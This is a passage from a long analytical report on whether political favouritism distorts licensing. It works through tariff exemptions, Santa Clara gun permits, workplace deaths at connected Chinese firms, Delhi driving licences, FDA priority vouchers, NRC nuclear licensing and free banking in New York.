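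Like the New York gun licences, these favours seem to have been cheap compared with what they were worth. Fotak told Bloomberg (*Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds*, 2024) that $35,000 in Republican donations was enough for the 3.9-point gain, and $4,000 in Democratic donations for the 3.4-point loss. An approval added about $51 million to the stock market value of a typical firm in the sample.

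### Reward or information?

Political connections can help a firm either because officials reward its support or because its contacts let it explain its case better. If an official learns from a lobbyist that a tariff will close a factory and grants an exemption for that reason, the official is following the published criteria.

The finding about lobbying fits both explanations. The finding about donations to Democrats is more useful. If donations only bought a hearing, money given to the party out of power might do nothing or help a little, but it should not reduce a firm's chances. Fotak and colleagues therefore concluded that the administration had rewarded its supporters and punished its opponents' supporters.

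The researchers tested whether firms giving to Democrats differed in some other way that made their requests weaker. They left out firms in strongly Republican states, in case officials were protecting places that China had targeted in retaliation. They also left out the industries that give most to Republicans, accounted for how many people each firm employed, and looked at cases in which several companies asked about the same product and got different answers. The results for donations held up in every test, but the effect of lobbying became statistically insignificant in several of them.

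Other results fit the reward explanation less well. Firms that donated to President Trump's inauguration or had former government officials on their boards were no more likely to win exemptions, although hiring lobbyists who worked for the administration at some point did help. Each exemption also covered every importer of the same product, so a favour to a supporter could benefit a rival that had backed the other side.

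The researchers did not think politics had completely taken over the process, because the official criteria also predicted approval. A product that firms could buy outside China was 3.3 points less likely to get an exemption, so a larger donation mattered about as much as one of the published criteria. A product's strategic importance to China mattered far more, cutting the chance of approval by 67 points in their model. They explain that the office virtually never approved strategically important products.

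Their own summary figures are hard to reconcile with this estimate. Products they classed as strategically important made up 62% of approved requests but only 35% of rejected ones. The finding about donations doesn't depend on the estimate, since it was much the same in a version of the model that left the criteria out. But the conflict weakens the study's reassuring finding that a published criterion mattered most.

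Stephen Vaughn, who oversaw the exemptions as the trade office's general counsel, told Bloomberg that the suggestion of partisan bias was "utterly false". He said that career staff had reviewed the requests, and that the Biden administration later reinstated or extended most of the exemptions that were due to expire. That is some evidence that the approved requests had merit, but it doesn't rule out favouritism, because officials who approve only deserving requests can still favour their friends by refusing equally deserving requests from others.

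### A comparison with steel

The same administration also taxed imported steel and aluminium, and the Department of Commerce handled requests for exemption from those tariffs. It posted each request online and invited objections, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues matched 14,671 of these requests to listed companies and found that neither donations nor lobbying was related to approval.

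They attribute the difference to openness and oversight. This is plausible, but the department also approved nearly 89% of the steel and aluminium requests. When almost everyone gets an exemption, applicants have much less reason to seek one as a favour, so the high approval rate could explain the result as well as oversight could.

Public records of donations did not prevent favouritism over Chinese goods, and investors seem to have used them to predict the decisions. When the office approved a request from a firm that leaned less towards the Republicans than most donors did, the firm's share price rose by about 2% over five days. Approval brought no clear gain for firms that leaned more towards the party, presumably because investors already expected it.

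This study comes closest of all the evidence to a proper test of who wins, because it covers refused applicants as well as successful ones and compares firms that look alike on paper. The researchers estimate that without political spending the office would have approved about 928 of the requests instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 understates the distortion because it subtracts the approvals that firms lost through politics from those they gained.

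The study covers one programme under one president, and the researchers say in ProMarket that they don't know whether other administrations would behave the same way. It also looks at tariff exemptions rather than permits for dangerous activities. If officials give an exemption to the wrong firm, the treasury loses money and a competitor suffers, but nobody is injured. Officials might be more careful when a bad decision could kill someone and end their own careers.

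### Gun permits in Santa Clara County

Officials in Santa Clara County, California, were no more careful with permits to carry concealed guns. State law gave the elected sheriff, Laurie Smith, discretion over who got one. (The Supreme Court's 2022 ruling has since pushed states like California towards rule-based permits.) In November 2022, a few days after she announced her retirement, a jury found her guilty of six counts of misconduct in office, and a judge formally removed her.

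The California regulator that enforces rules on political gifts attached the verdicts to *Closure Letter FPPC Case No. 2021-00041; In the Matter of Laurie Smith* (Castillo, 2023). The jury found that from 2015 to 2021 Smith had a policy or practice of granting permits based on whether applicants were "VIPs", the verdict's term for campaign donors, members of a charity linked to her office, prominent people and their associates, and people with a personal connection to her.

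Other applicants did not get an answer by the legal deadline. Smith's office left some applications pending indefinitely, without taking the fingerprints needed for a criminal background check. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office, which prosecuted the case because local prosecutors had conflicts of interest, says in *District Attorney Brooke Jenkins Announces Former Santa Clara County Sheriff Laurie Smith* that ordinary applications were left waiting while favoured ones went through quickly. The jury also found that Smith had accepted the use of a luxury suite at an ice hockey game from a permit applicant, and had committed perjury by leaving the gift off her annual declaration.

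The missing fingerprints are the clearest sign that this was not hazard control. To keep guns away from dangerous people, the office needed to find out which applicants were dangerous, and for many applicants it never checked. The Santa Clara County Civil Grand Jury's *Accusation* (2021) also made a broader charge that Smith had failed to investigate each ordinary applicant's reasons for wanting a gun, but the jury did not return a verdict on it.

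The jury established that Smith's office chose people for reasons other than safety, but the verdicts do not show that the favoured applicants were dangerous. The New York officers had approved people with histories of violence, whereas some of the Santa Clara permits were for company bodyguards, who may well have been safer than average.

### Why the bribery cases ended differently

Prosecutors also brought criminal bribery charges against people around the sheriff, with mixed results. In one case, the security company AS Solution agreed to give up to $90,000 to support Smith's 2018 re-election in return for 10 to 12 permits for its bodyguards, or about $8,000 a permit. Michael Nichols, a gunmaker, admitted helping to arrange the deal. Mercury News' *Major guilty plea in Santa Clara County gun permit corruption case* reports that he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour under an agreement that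 included a year in the county jail.

In July 2024 a jury convicted one of Smith's captains, James Jensen, of bribery and conspiracy over the same deal and acquitted a lawyer, Harpaul Nahal, NBC Bay Area's *Former Santa Clara County sheriff's captain found guilty of bribery, conspiracy* reports. Jensen's conviction was the fifth from the investigation, according to San Jose Inside's *Jury Convicts Former Santa Clara County Sheriff’s Captain of Bribery*. He got 10 months in jail.

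In a second case, prosecutors alleged that Thomas Moyer, Apple's head of security, had agreed to give the sheriff's office iPads worth nearly $70,000 in exchange for permits, according to NBC Bay Area's *Apple head of Global Security found not guilty in bribery trial*. A judge first threw out the charge against him. AppleInsider reports that Apple had received confirmation of the permits in 2018, before the alleged bribe, and that the judge saw no evidence that Moyer thought they depended on a gift. The case still went to trial in 2025. The jury acquitted Moyer and Jensen but could not agree about Rick Sung, Smith's former deputy, and the judge declared a mistrial for him, Los Gatan reported.

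Jensen was therefore guilty in one case and not guilty in another over the same kind of permit from the same office. To prove bribery, prosecutors had to show an agreement to trade the permit for the gift. The misconduct verdict against Smith did not require one. It was enough that she had sorted applicants by their importance and their connections to her. Bribery trials will usually miss this kind of patronage, because a donor who already expects good treatment doesn't need to ask for it.

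Journalists compared permit records with campaign finance reports and found that Smith's donors were about 14 times more likely to get a permit, according to NBC Bay Area's *Judge Dismisses Case Against Apple Executive Indicted in Campaign-Cash-for-Gun-Permits Scandal*. The gap is much larger than the one for tariffs, but the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between applicants. Donors may have had better reasons to want a gun, or cleaner records, and nobody can check the records of applicants whose fingerprints the office never took.

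### A bribed chairman in Michigan

Rick Johnson, a former speaker of Michigan's House of Representatives, chaired the board that licensed the state's medical marijuana businesses from 2017 to 2019. In 2023 he pleaded guilty in federal court to accepting more than $110,000 in bribes, and a judge sentenced him to 55 months in prison. Two lobbyists and a businessman who had paid him also pleaded guilty. In return, Johnson had given them inside information about the board and help with licence applications.

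Unlike a sheriff, Johnson shared his power with his fellow board members. He could still help applicants, because a chairman who knows what the board wants can help a client satisfy it without controlling anyone else's vote. As in New York, some of the money came through go-betweens whose business was getting licences for others.

Like the New York convictions, his guilty plea proves that favouritism occurred but not how common it is. Prosecutors also did not have to prove that the businesses that paid him were less safe than those that didn't.

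### Deaths at connected firms

Researchers have to count harm as well as approvals to find out whether connections make an activity more dangerous. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) counted 1,332 deaths at work between 2008 and 2013 at 276 listed Chinese companies in coal mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction.

A firm counted as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was located, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank. Connected firms had a raw rate of 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, 3.5 times the rate of 0.024 at other firms. Some of this gap was due to factors other than influence, because connected firms were larger and more often state-owned.

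After allowing for these differences, and for industry, province and year, Fisman and Wang estimate that the death rate at connected firms was about three times the rate at other firms. They also compared the same firms with and without a connected executive, using only firms that gained or lost one during the period. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a firm, such as a deep mine or an old factory. The death rate was still more than twice as high in the connected years.

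Firms do not acquire connections at random, so the researchers considered other explanations. Former officials might be bad managers, but their firms were more profitable than others. Firms might hire them because they expect accidents and want help with the consequences. If so, an accident should lower a connected firm's share price less, but connected firms' shares fell by roughly 8% more than other firms' over the next 30 trading days. Connected firms might also be worse at hiding deaths, but the gap between connected and other firms was at least as large for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to conceal.

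Fisman and Wang think that connected firms save money on safety because inspectors leave them alone. In years without a fatal accident, the press reported no major safety violations at connected firms, but did so in 4.6% of cases at similar unconnected firms. In years with a fatal accident, the rates were almost identical, at about 16%. This suggests that connections protect a firm from inspection before an accident but not from punishment afterwards. But the numbers are small, and the difference in years without a fatal accident could be due to chance.

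Most of this evidence concerns enforcement rather than the decision to grant a licence. The two are linked, since a Chinese firm in a hazardous industry needs dozens of approvals to operate, and a well-connected executive can speed them up. But Fisman and Wang had no data on licence applications. Their results show that connected firms were more dangerous, but not whether officials should have refused them a licence or inspected them more often after granting one.

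### When inspectors' careers depended on safety

From 2004 the Chinese government set each province a ceiling on deaths at work. Provinces then began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials from promotion if deaths exceeded their local limit. Provinces adopted the rules at different times, and 11 of the 31 still had not by mid-2014, so Fisman and Wang could compare provinces with and without them.

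They used a simple model to explain why such a rule might matter most at connected firms. Suppose that *a* is the cost to a regulator of inspecting a firm, including any trouble from its powerful friends. *D* is the damage to the regulator's career from a fatal accident, and *p* is the chance of one, in each of two periods, at a firm that skimps on safety. The share of firms that skimp then settles at

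*r* = *a* / [*p*(2 − *p*)*D*]

The term *p*(2 − *p*) is the chance that a firm that skimps has at least one accident over the two periods. If the formula gives a number above 1, inspection isn't worthwhile for the regulator, and every firm of that type skimps.

If *p* is 0.1, *D* is 100, and an inspection costs 10 at an ordinary firm and 20 at a connected one, about 53% of ordinary firms skimp. The formula gives more than 1 for connected firms, so nobody inspects them and all of them skimp. If making promotion depend on safety raises *D* to 500, the shares fall to about 11% of ordinary firms and 21% of connected ones, and the gap shrinks from 47 percentage points to about 10.

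The data show a similar pattern. In provinces that adopted the rule during the study, the death rate fell by 86% at connected firms and by 30% at other firms. After the usual adjustments, the gap between the two groups was close to zero wherever the rule was in force. If this is right, a connected firm's advantage depends on what the official stands to lose, which a government can change without removing officials' discretion.

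One reason for caution is that provinces chose whether to adopt the rule, and those with more coal mining were more likely to do so, although the results were the same after Fisman and Wang accounted for this. Another is that an official whose promotion depends on the number of deaths has a new reason to hide them, which may be easiest with the help of a friendly firm.

Two of the model's predictions also failed. Connected firms kept their extra profits after inspectors stopped sparing them, and firms kept hiring former officials. Fisman and Wang suspect that connected firms found another use for their influence, because they were fined for pollution less often than other firms after the rule came in. That result became statistically insignificant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself. Still, if they are right, some of the danger may have shifted from workers to people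 living near the firms.

### Driving licences in Delhi

The evidence so far is observational, so hidden differences between applicants could explain it. In *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), Marianne Bertrand, Simeon Djankov, Rema Hanna and Sendhil Mullainathan avoided this problem by randomly assigning people who wanted driving licences in Delhi to three groups. They offered one group a cash bonus for getting a licence quickly, offered another free driving lessons, and left the third to apply in the normal way. Later they gave the applicants a separate driving test, without the licensing office's involvement.

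Applicants in both the bonus and lesson groups were more likely to get a licence than those left alone. But those in the bonus group more often paid money beyond the official fees, and more often got a licence without being able to drive. Fisman and Wang cite the experiment as one of the few studies to show bribery undermining a rule that protects the public, whereas most earlier research dealt with rules that merely slow down business.

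Applicants paid private agents to deal with the licensing office instead of bribing officials directly. The researchers also sent people posing as customers to these agents, and found that agents could arrange licences for people who skipped the driving test. The official requirement was sensible and applied to everyone, but applicants could pay to avoid the only part that measured danger.

Chance decided who was offered the bonus, so the bonus must have caused the difference between the groups. The experiment supports a prediction that follows from Krueger's work, that people will spend more on improper approvals when a licence becomes more valuable to them. It is evidence about bribery, not patronage, because the agents served anyone who could pay, with or without connections in the office. It also measured driving skill rather than crashes, and some of the people who couldn't drive may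 have learned before they took a car onto the road, or never driven at all.

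## Have any licensing regimes kept to hazard control?

The American systems for approving medicines and nuclear reactors are two of the strongest candidates. For most of their history, officials in both have decided applications mainly on whether the product would hurt people. Both systems have failed badly at times, and since 2025 the second Trump administration has changed how both work.

### How a medicine wins approval

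The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses *approval regulation*, which requires testing before release and lets a regulator block release based on the results. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Phase 1 trials usually test for a safe dose in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials, which may involve thousands, compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.

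The company puts the results into a dossier, with manufacturing details and a draft label. Staff have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. A team of doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists then reviews the evidence, usually within six to ten months. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, reports that review scientists and their immediate supervisors have nearly always made the decision, without the involvement of political appointees.

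The law requires the FDA to approve a drug unless it finds one of a list of defects, such as too little evidence of safety. This is formally a rule-based licence with no cap on the number of approvals. But reviewers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, so it matters what motivates them.

### The agency's good name

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency's power rests on its reputation among scientists, doctors, courts and Congress. Officials protect that reputation because approving one dangerous product could ruin it, as in his 2004 model.

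Thalidomide is an important part of his account. The sedative was already popular in Europe when an American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety although the company pressed her to approve it. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey became a national heroine, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

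Honest companies also benefit from a strict regulator, since doctors trust a drug partly because it was approved. An official who sold approvals would damage the agency's reputation, which colleagues and companies both rely on. The history is good evidence of what officials worried about, but it is hard to separate the effect of reputation from the effects of law and professional training, which pushed in the same direction. Concern for reputation can also make an agency too slow, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified, while families rarely know when a relative died because a good drug was delayed.

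### Bribes for a place in the queue

Reputation did not stop some FDA officials from taking bribes in the 1980s. In 1984 Congress made it much easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. Manufacturers no longer had to repeat full trials and mainly had to show that a copy delivered the same dose into the blood. The FDA then received many applications, and the first copy approved could take much of the market, so a reviewer could do a company a large favour by moving its application up the queue.

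Mylan, a manufacturer, suspected that the FDA was favouring its rivals and hired private detectives, who searched the rubbish of Charles Chang, an FDA branch chief. The company took the evidence to Congress in 1988. Chang had accepted gifts including a trip round the world, and he and other FDA employees pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Investigators also found that some companies had faked their tests. Vitarine, for example, had put the brand-name drug inside its own capsules for the test that was supposed to compare its product with the brand-name one.

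The scandal is awkward for Carpenter's argument, because these officials worked for an agency with a strong reputation to protect. They may have thought favours were safe because they were handling copies of familiar drugs, which seemed unlikely to cause a disaster like thalidomide. But because tests were faked, the harm went beyond unfairness between companies. It took an aggrieved competitor to expose the bribery. In 1992 Congress gave the FDA power to ban people and companies convicted of such crimes from taking part in drug approvals.

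### Fees and deadlines

That year Congress also let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency agreed to meet review deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years. A company pays whether or not it wins approval, and similar applications get the same deadline, so the fees give the agency little room to favour particular applicants. The greater worry is capture by the whole industry, since a regulator that depends on companies' money may become too eager to please them.

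Deadlines seem to have made drug approvals somewhat less safe. In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012.

The consumer group CSPI (2026) cites a related finding from the medical journal *BMJ* that drugs approved through the FDA's faster pathways between 1997 and 2014 had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. This is weaker evidence because those pathways are for serious diseases, where accepting more uncertainty can be reasonable.

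### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, began a programme that let officials choose which companies would get a much faster review. FDA's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months, compared with six months or more under its other priority programmes. Companies can't sell these vouchers, but the price of an older kind gives some idea of what a faster review is worth. By 2016 four of those, which typically save about four months, had sold for an average of around $200 million each.

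A drug qualifies if it serves one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving manufacturing to the United States, and increasing affordability. The last two depend on a company's factories and prices, not on whether its drug is safe. In FDA (2025), Makary said that vouchers went to products where "the company has agreed to increase affordability", bring manufacturing home or address a health need. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Picks Nine Drugs for Fast-Track Reviews in New Program* (2025) described the vouchers as rewards for companies that went along with the administration's priorities.

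CSPI listed all 22 vouchers awarded by May 2026 and searched the FDA's press releases and podcasts for the reasons.

| Announced | Recipients | Reasons CSPI found |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Merck Serono, Sanofi, Achieve, Regeneron, Dompé, Revolution Medicines, Disc Medicine, Phlow, US Antibiotics | Unmet need (2), US manufacturing (2), affordability (1), none (4) |
| November 2025 | Boehringer Ingelheim, Johnson & Johnson, GlaxoSmithKline, Vertex, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk | Affordability, US manufacturing and unmet need for Lilly and Novo Nordisk; none (4) |
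| December 2025 | Johnson & Johnson, Merck (2) | Affordability for both Merck drugs; none (1) |
| April–May 2026 | Compass Pathways, Usona Institute, Transcend, Partner Therapeutics | None (4) |

The count of 13 vouchers without a reason is slightly unfair to the FDA, because its headline for Johnson & Johnson's December award cited strong trial results. CSPI found a reason for nine drugs. The most common was affordability, which applied to five of them, but the FDA has acknowledged that it has no legal authority over drug prices.

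The FDA had already awarded 15 vouchers by 5 December 2025, the date of the first version of its manual for choosing recipients. The current version, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), leaves the choice to one senior official, such as the deputy chief medical officer. This official must record a reason but doesn't have to rank or compare the candidates, so it is hard to tell whether a company that missed out had a stronger case.

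Ten of the 22 vouchers went to companies that had made drug-pricing deals with the White House. That is weak evidence of favouritism, because large companies probably have more drugs ready for review. The timing is stronger evidence. People involved told Perrone that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk before a news conference at which President Trump announced price cuts on their obesity drugs. In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it announced three.

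The senior minority members of the House and Senate committees overseeing the FDA, Democrat Frank Pallone and independent Bernie Sanders, warned that the programme could become a "lucrative gift" for the president's favourites, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). Carpenter, another early critic, warned with two colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the vouchers could undermine trust in the agency, according to Wonder's summary of their article in *Flaws in the FDA's new priority voucher program* (2025).

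The FDA replies that a voucher gives a drug a faster review but doesn't guarantee approval. According to the FDA's *FAQs*, the council of senior officials that discusses each drug gives only non-binding advice, and the usual centres make the decision. A spokesperson told Inside Health Policy (*Auchincloss Calls FDA Voucher Program ‘Illegal,’ Warns Of Political Pressure*, 2026) that the agency's general powers allow it to decide which reviews come first. Some evidence supports this defence. The FDA rejected one of the voucher drugs, Disc Medicine's bitopertin, and the manual lets reviewers ask for more time.

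But there is also evidence that political appointees interfered in reviews. Perrone's sources said that two senior officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted it was legal. Lilly pressed reviewers to check its application in one week instead of the usual 60 days, and they settled on two weeks. When reviewers worried about missing data, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

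Those accounts are anonymous, but BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’* (2026) reports that the acting head of the drug centre confirmed in a memo that one of his predecessors had interfered in the review of Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield. Sanofi had reportedly asked to give its voucher back. Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA officials express concerns around remaining expertise, political influence at agency* reports that Janet Woodcock, a former FDA leader, told the outlet the administration had breached the barrier between politics and drug review. Richard Pazdur, another former leader, said much the same at a meeting the outlet reported on.

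Companies were more positive. Johnson & Johnson and Merck, which both held vouchers, supported the programme at a public hearing in June 2026, though Johnson & Johnson wanted a more structured process (Fierce Biotech, *At first public hearing for FDA's CNPV program*, 2026).

The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, having approved 12 of the 22 drugs, but the FDA told BioSpace that work on it was continuing (*FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, 2026). The agency has lost about a fifth of its workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times (*White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer, is running it until the Senate confirms a commissioner. Lupkin (2026), in *After the White House pulls its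 nominee to lead the FDA*, says he has a fairly good reputation among career staff.

The way the FDA awarded faster reviews under Makary fits the definition of drift, because a company's place in the queue came to depend partly on what it gave the administration. Companies mostly gave lower prices and American factories, which may benefit the public, so this differs from Chang's bribes. The evidence that approval itself has drifted is much weaker. It consists mainly of the pressure on reviewers, and nobody has shown that the FDA approved a dangerous drug as a favour.

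### Promoting reactors and licensing them

American nuclear regulation began with a conflict of interest. The country's reactors grew out of its weapons programme, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran that programme, had most of the expertise. When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

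Two years later a company applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, said there was not enough evidence that it would be safe. The commission withheld their report from the public and granted the construction permit anyway. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

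By the early 1970s the commission's critics included some of its own researchers, who doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving research and promotion to a new energy agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC has five commissioners who serve fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

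The split did not immediately produce a strict regulator. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had only very minor effects on health, but the presidential commission that investigated it found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes the reforms that followed, which included a separate enforcement office.

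The NRC made a worse lapse in judgement in 2001. It wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks, but the owner asked for more time and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced its decision to allow the delay.

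Even so, American plants have a good safety record. The split probably helped, but so did better equipment and the industry's own safety organisation. No similar country without a split offers a clean comparison.

### The nuclear regulator since May 2025

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump blamed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for stifling nuclear power. According to the order, only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation, compared with 133 authorised between 1954 and 1978. High construction costs and weak demand also stopped many projects, so these figures don't show how much of the decline was the NRC's fault.

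Executive Order 14300 requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and consider economic and national security benefits alongside safety, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order suggested that this gave it a reason to be slow. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the NRC now faces limits on the fees it can collect if a review overruns.

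Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Fixed terms exist largely to prevent such dismissals, so this was probably the act that most directly weakened the NRC's independence. A commissioner who wants to refuse a licence that the White House supports must now consider the risk of losing the job.

Several later changes reduce outside scrutiny:

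- **Inspection.** An internal document seen by CNN proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, Nilsen reports, although the inspectors based at each plant would stay.
- **Hearings.** A rule published on 3 November 2026 sets strict deadlines for disputes over licences and ends the NRC staff's duty to provide a file of documents for them, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
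- **Expert advice.** A rule published on 17 November would stop the automatic referral of licence renewals to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and end its regular reviews of safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says it takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

Congress has been divided over how far to change nuclear regulation. In November 2026 the House passed one bill that would end compulsory hearings on certain applications when no affected party asks for one, and another that would require the Department of Energy to disclose more about the nuclear facilities it authorises (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). In a September letter to the NRC, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether anyone had assessed the combined effect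 of 27 rule changes on safety. It was particularly concerned about a proposal to drop the requirement that plants keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, a former plant inspector, defended the agency's autonomy in June 2026, arguing that rising demand for power requires regulators to move faster (Acharya, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, 2026). Some of the new rules do keep the safety test. In October the NRC let applicants use data from reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and War, but applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the tested one (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC also dropped two of its proposed restrictions on hearings.

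None of this is evidence that the NRC favours particular companies. The deadlines and looser rules apply to every applicant, so the immediate risk is weaker hazard control for all of them. But with less independent commissioners and less outside scrutiny, favouritism would be easier to practise and harder to detect.

### What the better years had in common

The two regimes shared several features in their better years, but the evidence that each one restrained favouritism varies a great deal.

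*Measurable harm* is the explanation with the best support. Drug trials measure danger before officials decide, and later injuries can show that an approval was a mistake. In China, the gap in workplace deaths between connected and unconnected firms almost disappeared in provinces where officials' promotion depended on those deaths. Reactors fit this explanation less well because serious accidents are too rare to show how safe a reactor is, so inspectors have to rely on warning signs such as faulty equipment and radiation doses.

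There is also some evidence that the *lack of a numerical cap* helps keep licensing to hazard control. Idaho's liquor licences show how a cap can make permission valuable, and neither the FDA nor the NRC limits how many safe products it may approve. But reviewers' time is limited, so an earlier place in the queue can be worth a great deal even when licences are unlimited. Companies bribed Chang to get earlier places, and the vouchers gave officials a new way to award them.

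*Specialist staff* clearly help a regulator find hazards. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had caught significant problems that the plants had missed, and FDA reviewers spotted gaps in Lilly's application. It is less clear whether expertise also prevents favouritism, since Chang was worth bribing because he was a technical reviewer.

A *public record* is a plausible safeguard. The Atomic Energy Commission would have found it harder to approve Fermi 1 if its advisers' doubts had been public. But published documents did not expose the generic-drug bribes or the hole at Davis-Besse, so a record is of limited use when the people writing it are dishonest or have missed the problem.

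*Repeated dealings* have the weakest support. A company that expects to deal with the same reviewers for decades has a reason not to deceive them, and reviewers learn which companies to trust. But bribery also depends on trust, which Chang and the companies that paid him had plenty of chances to build.

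## Does replacing discretion with fixed rules stop favouritism, and at what cost?

Even in their better years, the FDA and the NRC left a lot to their officials' judgement. Other governments have tried to stop favouritism by removing that judgement. The most useful cases are New York's banks, American gun permits and radio frequencies, because the way of licensing each activity changed while the activity itself stayed much the same.

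### Bank charters as party property

In the early nineteenth century, American banks issued their own paper money. Each note was a promise to pay gold or silver on demand, and it passed between strangers, so a reckless banker could harm people who had never dealt with him. New York required each bank to obtain a charter, a special Act of the state legislature, partly to keep reckless bankers out.

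Legislators granted few bank charters, which made each one valuable. *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (Bodenhorn 2006) traces allegations of bribery back to at least 1804, when a state senator promised two others shares in a proposed bank and guaranteed that they could resell them at a profit. Bribes usually took the form of promised shares, which cost a bank's promoters nothing if their request for a charter failed, as most did.

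To reduce corruption, New York's 1821 constitution required a two-thirds majority in both houses for every bank charter. Supporters hoped that only deserving bankers would get charters. Critics replied that promoters would just have to win over more legislators. The state chartered only 12 banks from 1821 to 1828.

By then Martin Van Buren, a future president, led the state's dominant political organisation. Its leaders used bank charters to reward loyal party members, mostly without enriching themselves, so the favouritism involved patronage as well as bribery. Between 1830 and 1837 the lower house received 535 petitions for bank charters, of which 53 became law.

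The men appointed to distribute a new bank's shares could then reward their friends. About 500 people applied for shares in the Jefferson County Bank, chartered in 1836. The nine distributors took 250 shares each, the legal limit, and seven other men got 7,695 of the 12,000. The state's bank commissioners, whom Van Buren's own party had appointed, criticised the arrangement and suggested it was typical.

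In 1837 a financial panic and anger over such favours helped the rival Whig party win the legislature, which passed a "free banking" law in April 1838. The Democratic governor, William Marcy, signed it reluctantly, because his party would lose a source of patronage.

### How free banking worked

Under the new law, anyone with a minimum amount of capital could open a bank. The banker deposited approved government bonds or mortgages with the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, and received banknotes to issue against them. He kept the interest on the bonds as long as he paid gold or silver to anyone who presented a note. If he refused, the comptroller could sell the bonds and pay the noteholders. The comptroller didn't have to judge whether the banker was competent or honest, and had no reason to ask which party he supported.

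The first version was seriously flawed because the comptroller could accept bonds at their face value even when they were worth less. In an example from Dwyer (1996), *Wildcat Banking, Banking Panics, and Free Banking in the United States*, a swindler could pay $80,000 for bonds with a face value of $100,000, receive $100,000 in notes, spend them on $90,000 worth of goods and leave the state with a $10,000 profit.

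In 1840 the legislature told the comptroller to use the market price if it was lower. The constitution of 1846 gave noteholders first claim on a failed bank's assets and, from 1850, made shareholders liable for its debts up to the value of their shares. Rolnick and Weber (1988) point out in *Explaining the Demand for Free Bank Notes* that even these rules didn't guarantee full backing. A banker could buy more bonds with his first batch of notes, deposit those for a second batch, and end up with many more notes than his own capital could cover.

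### Did corruption fall?

Bodenhorn argues that free banking reduced corruption, because an official applying a clear procedure has less to sell than a legislator deciding whether a bank may exist. This is plausible, but the article documents corruption before 1838 and doesn't measure it afterwards.

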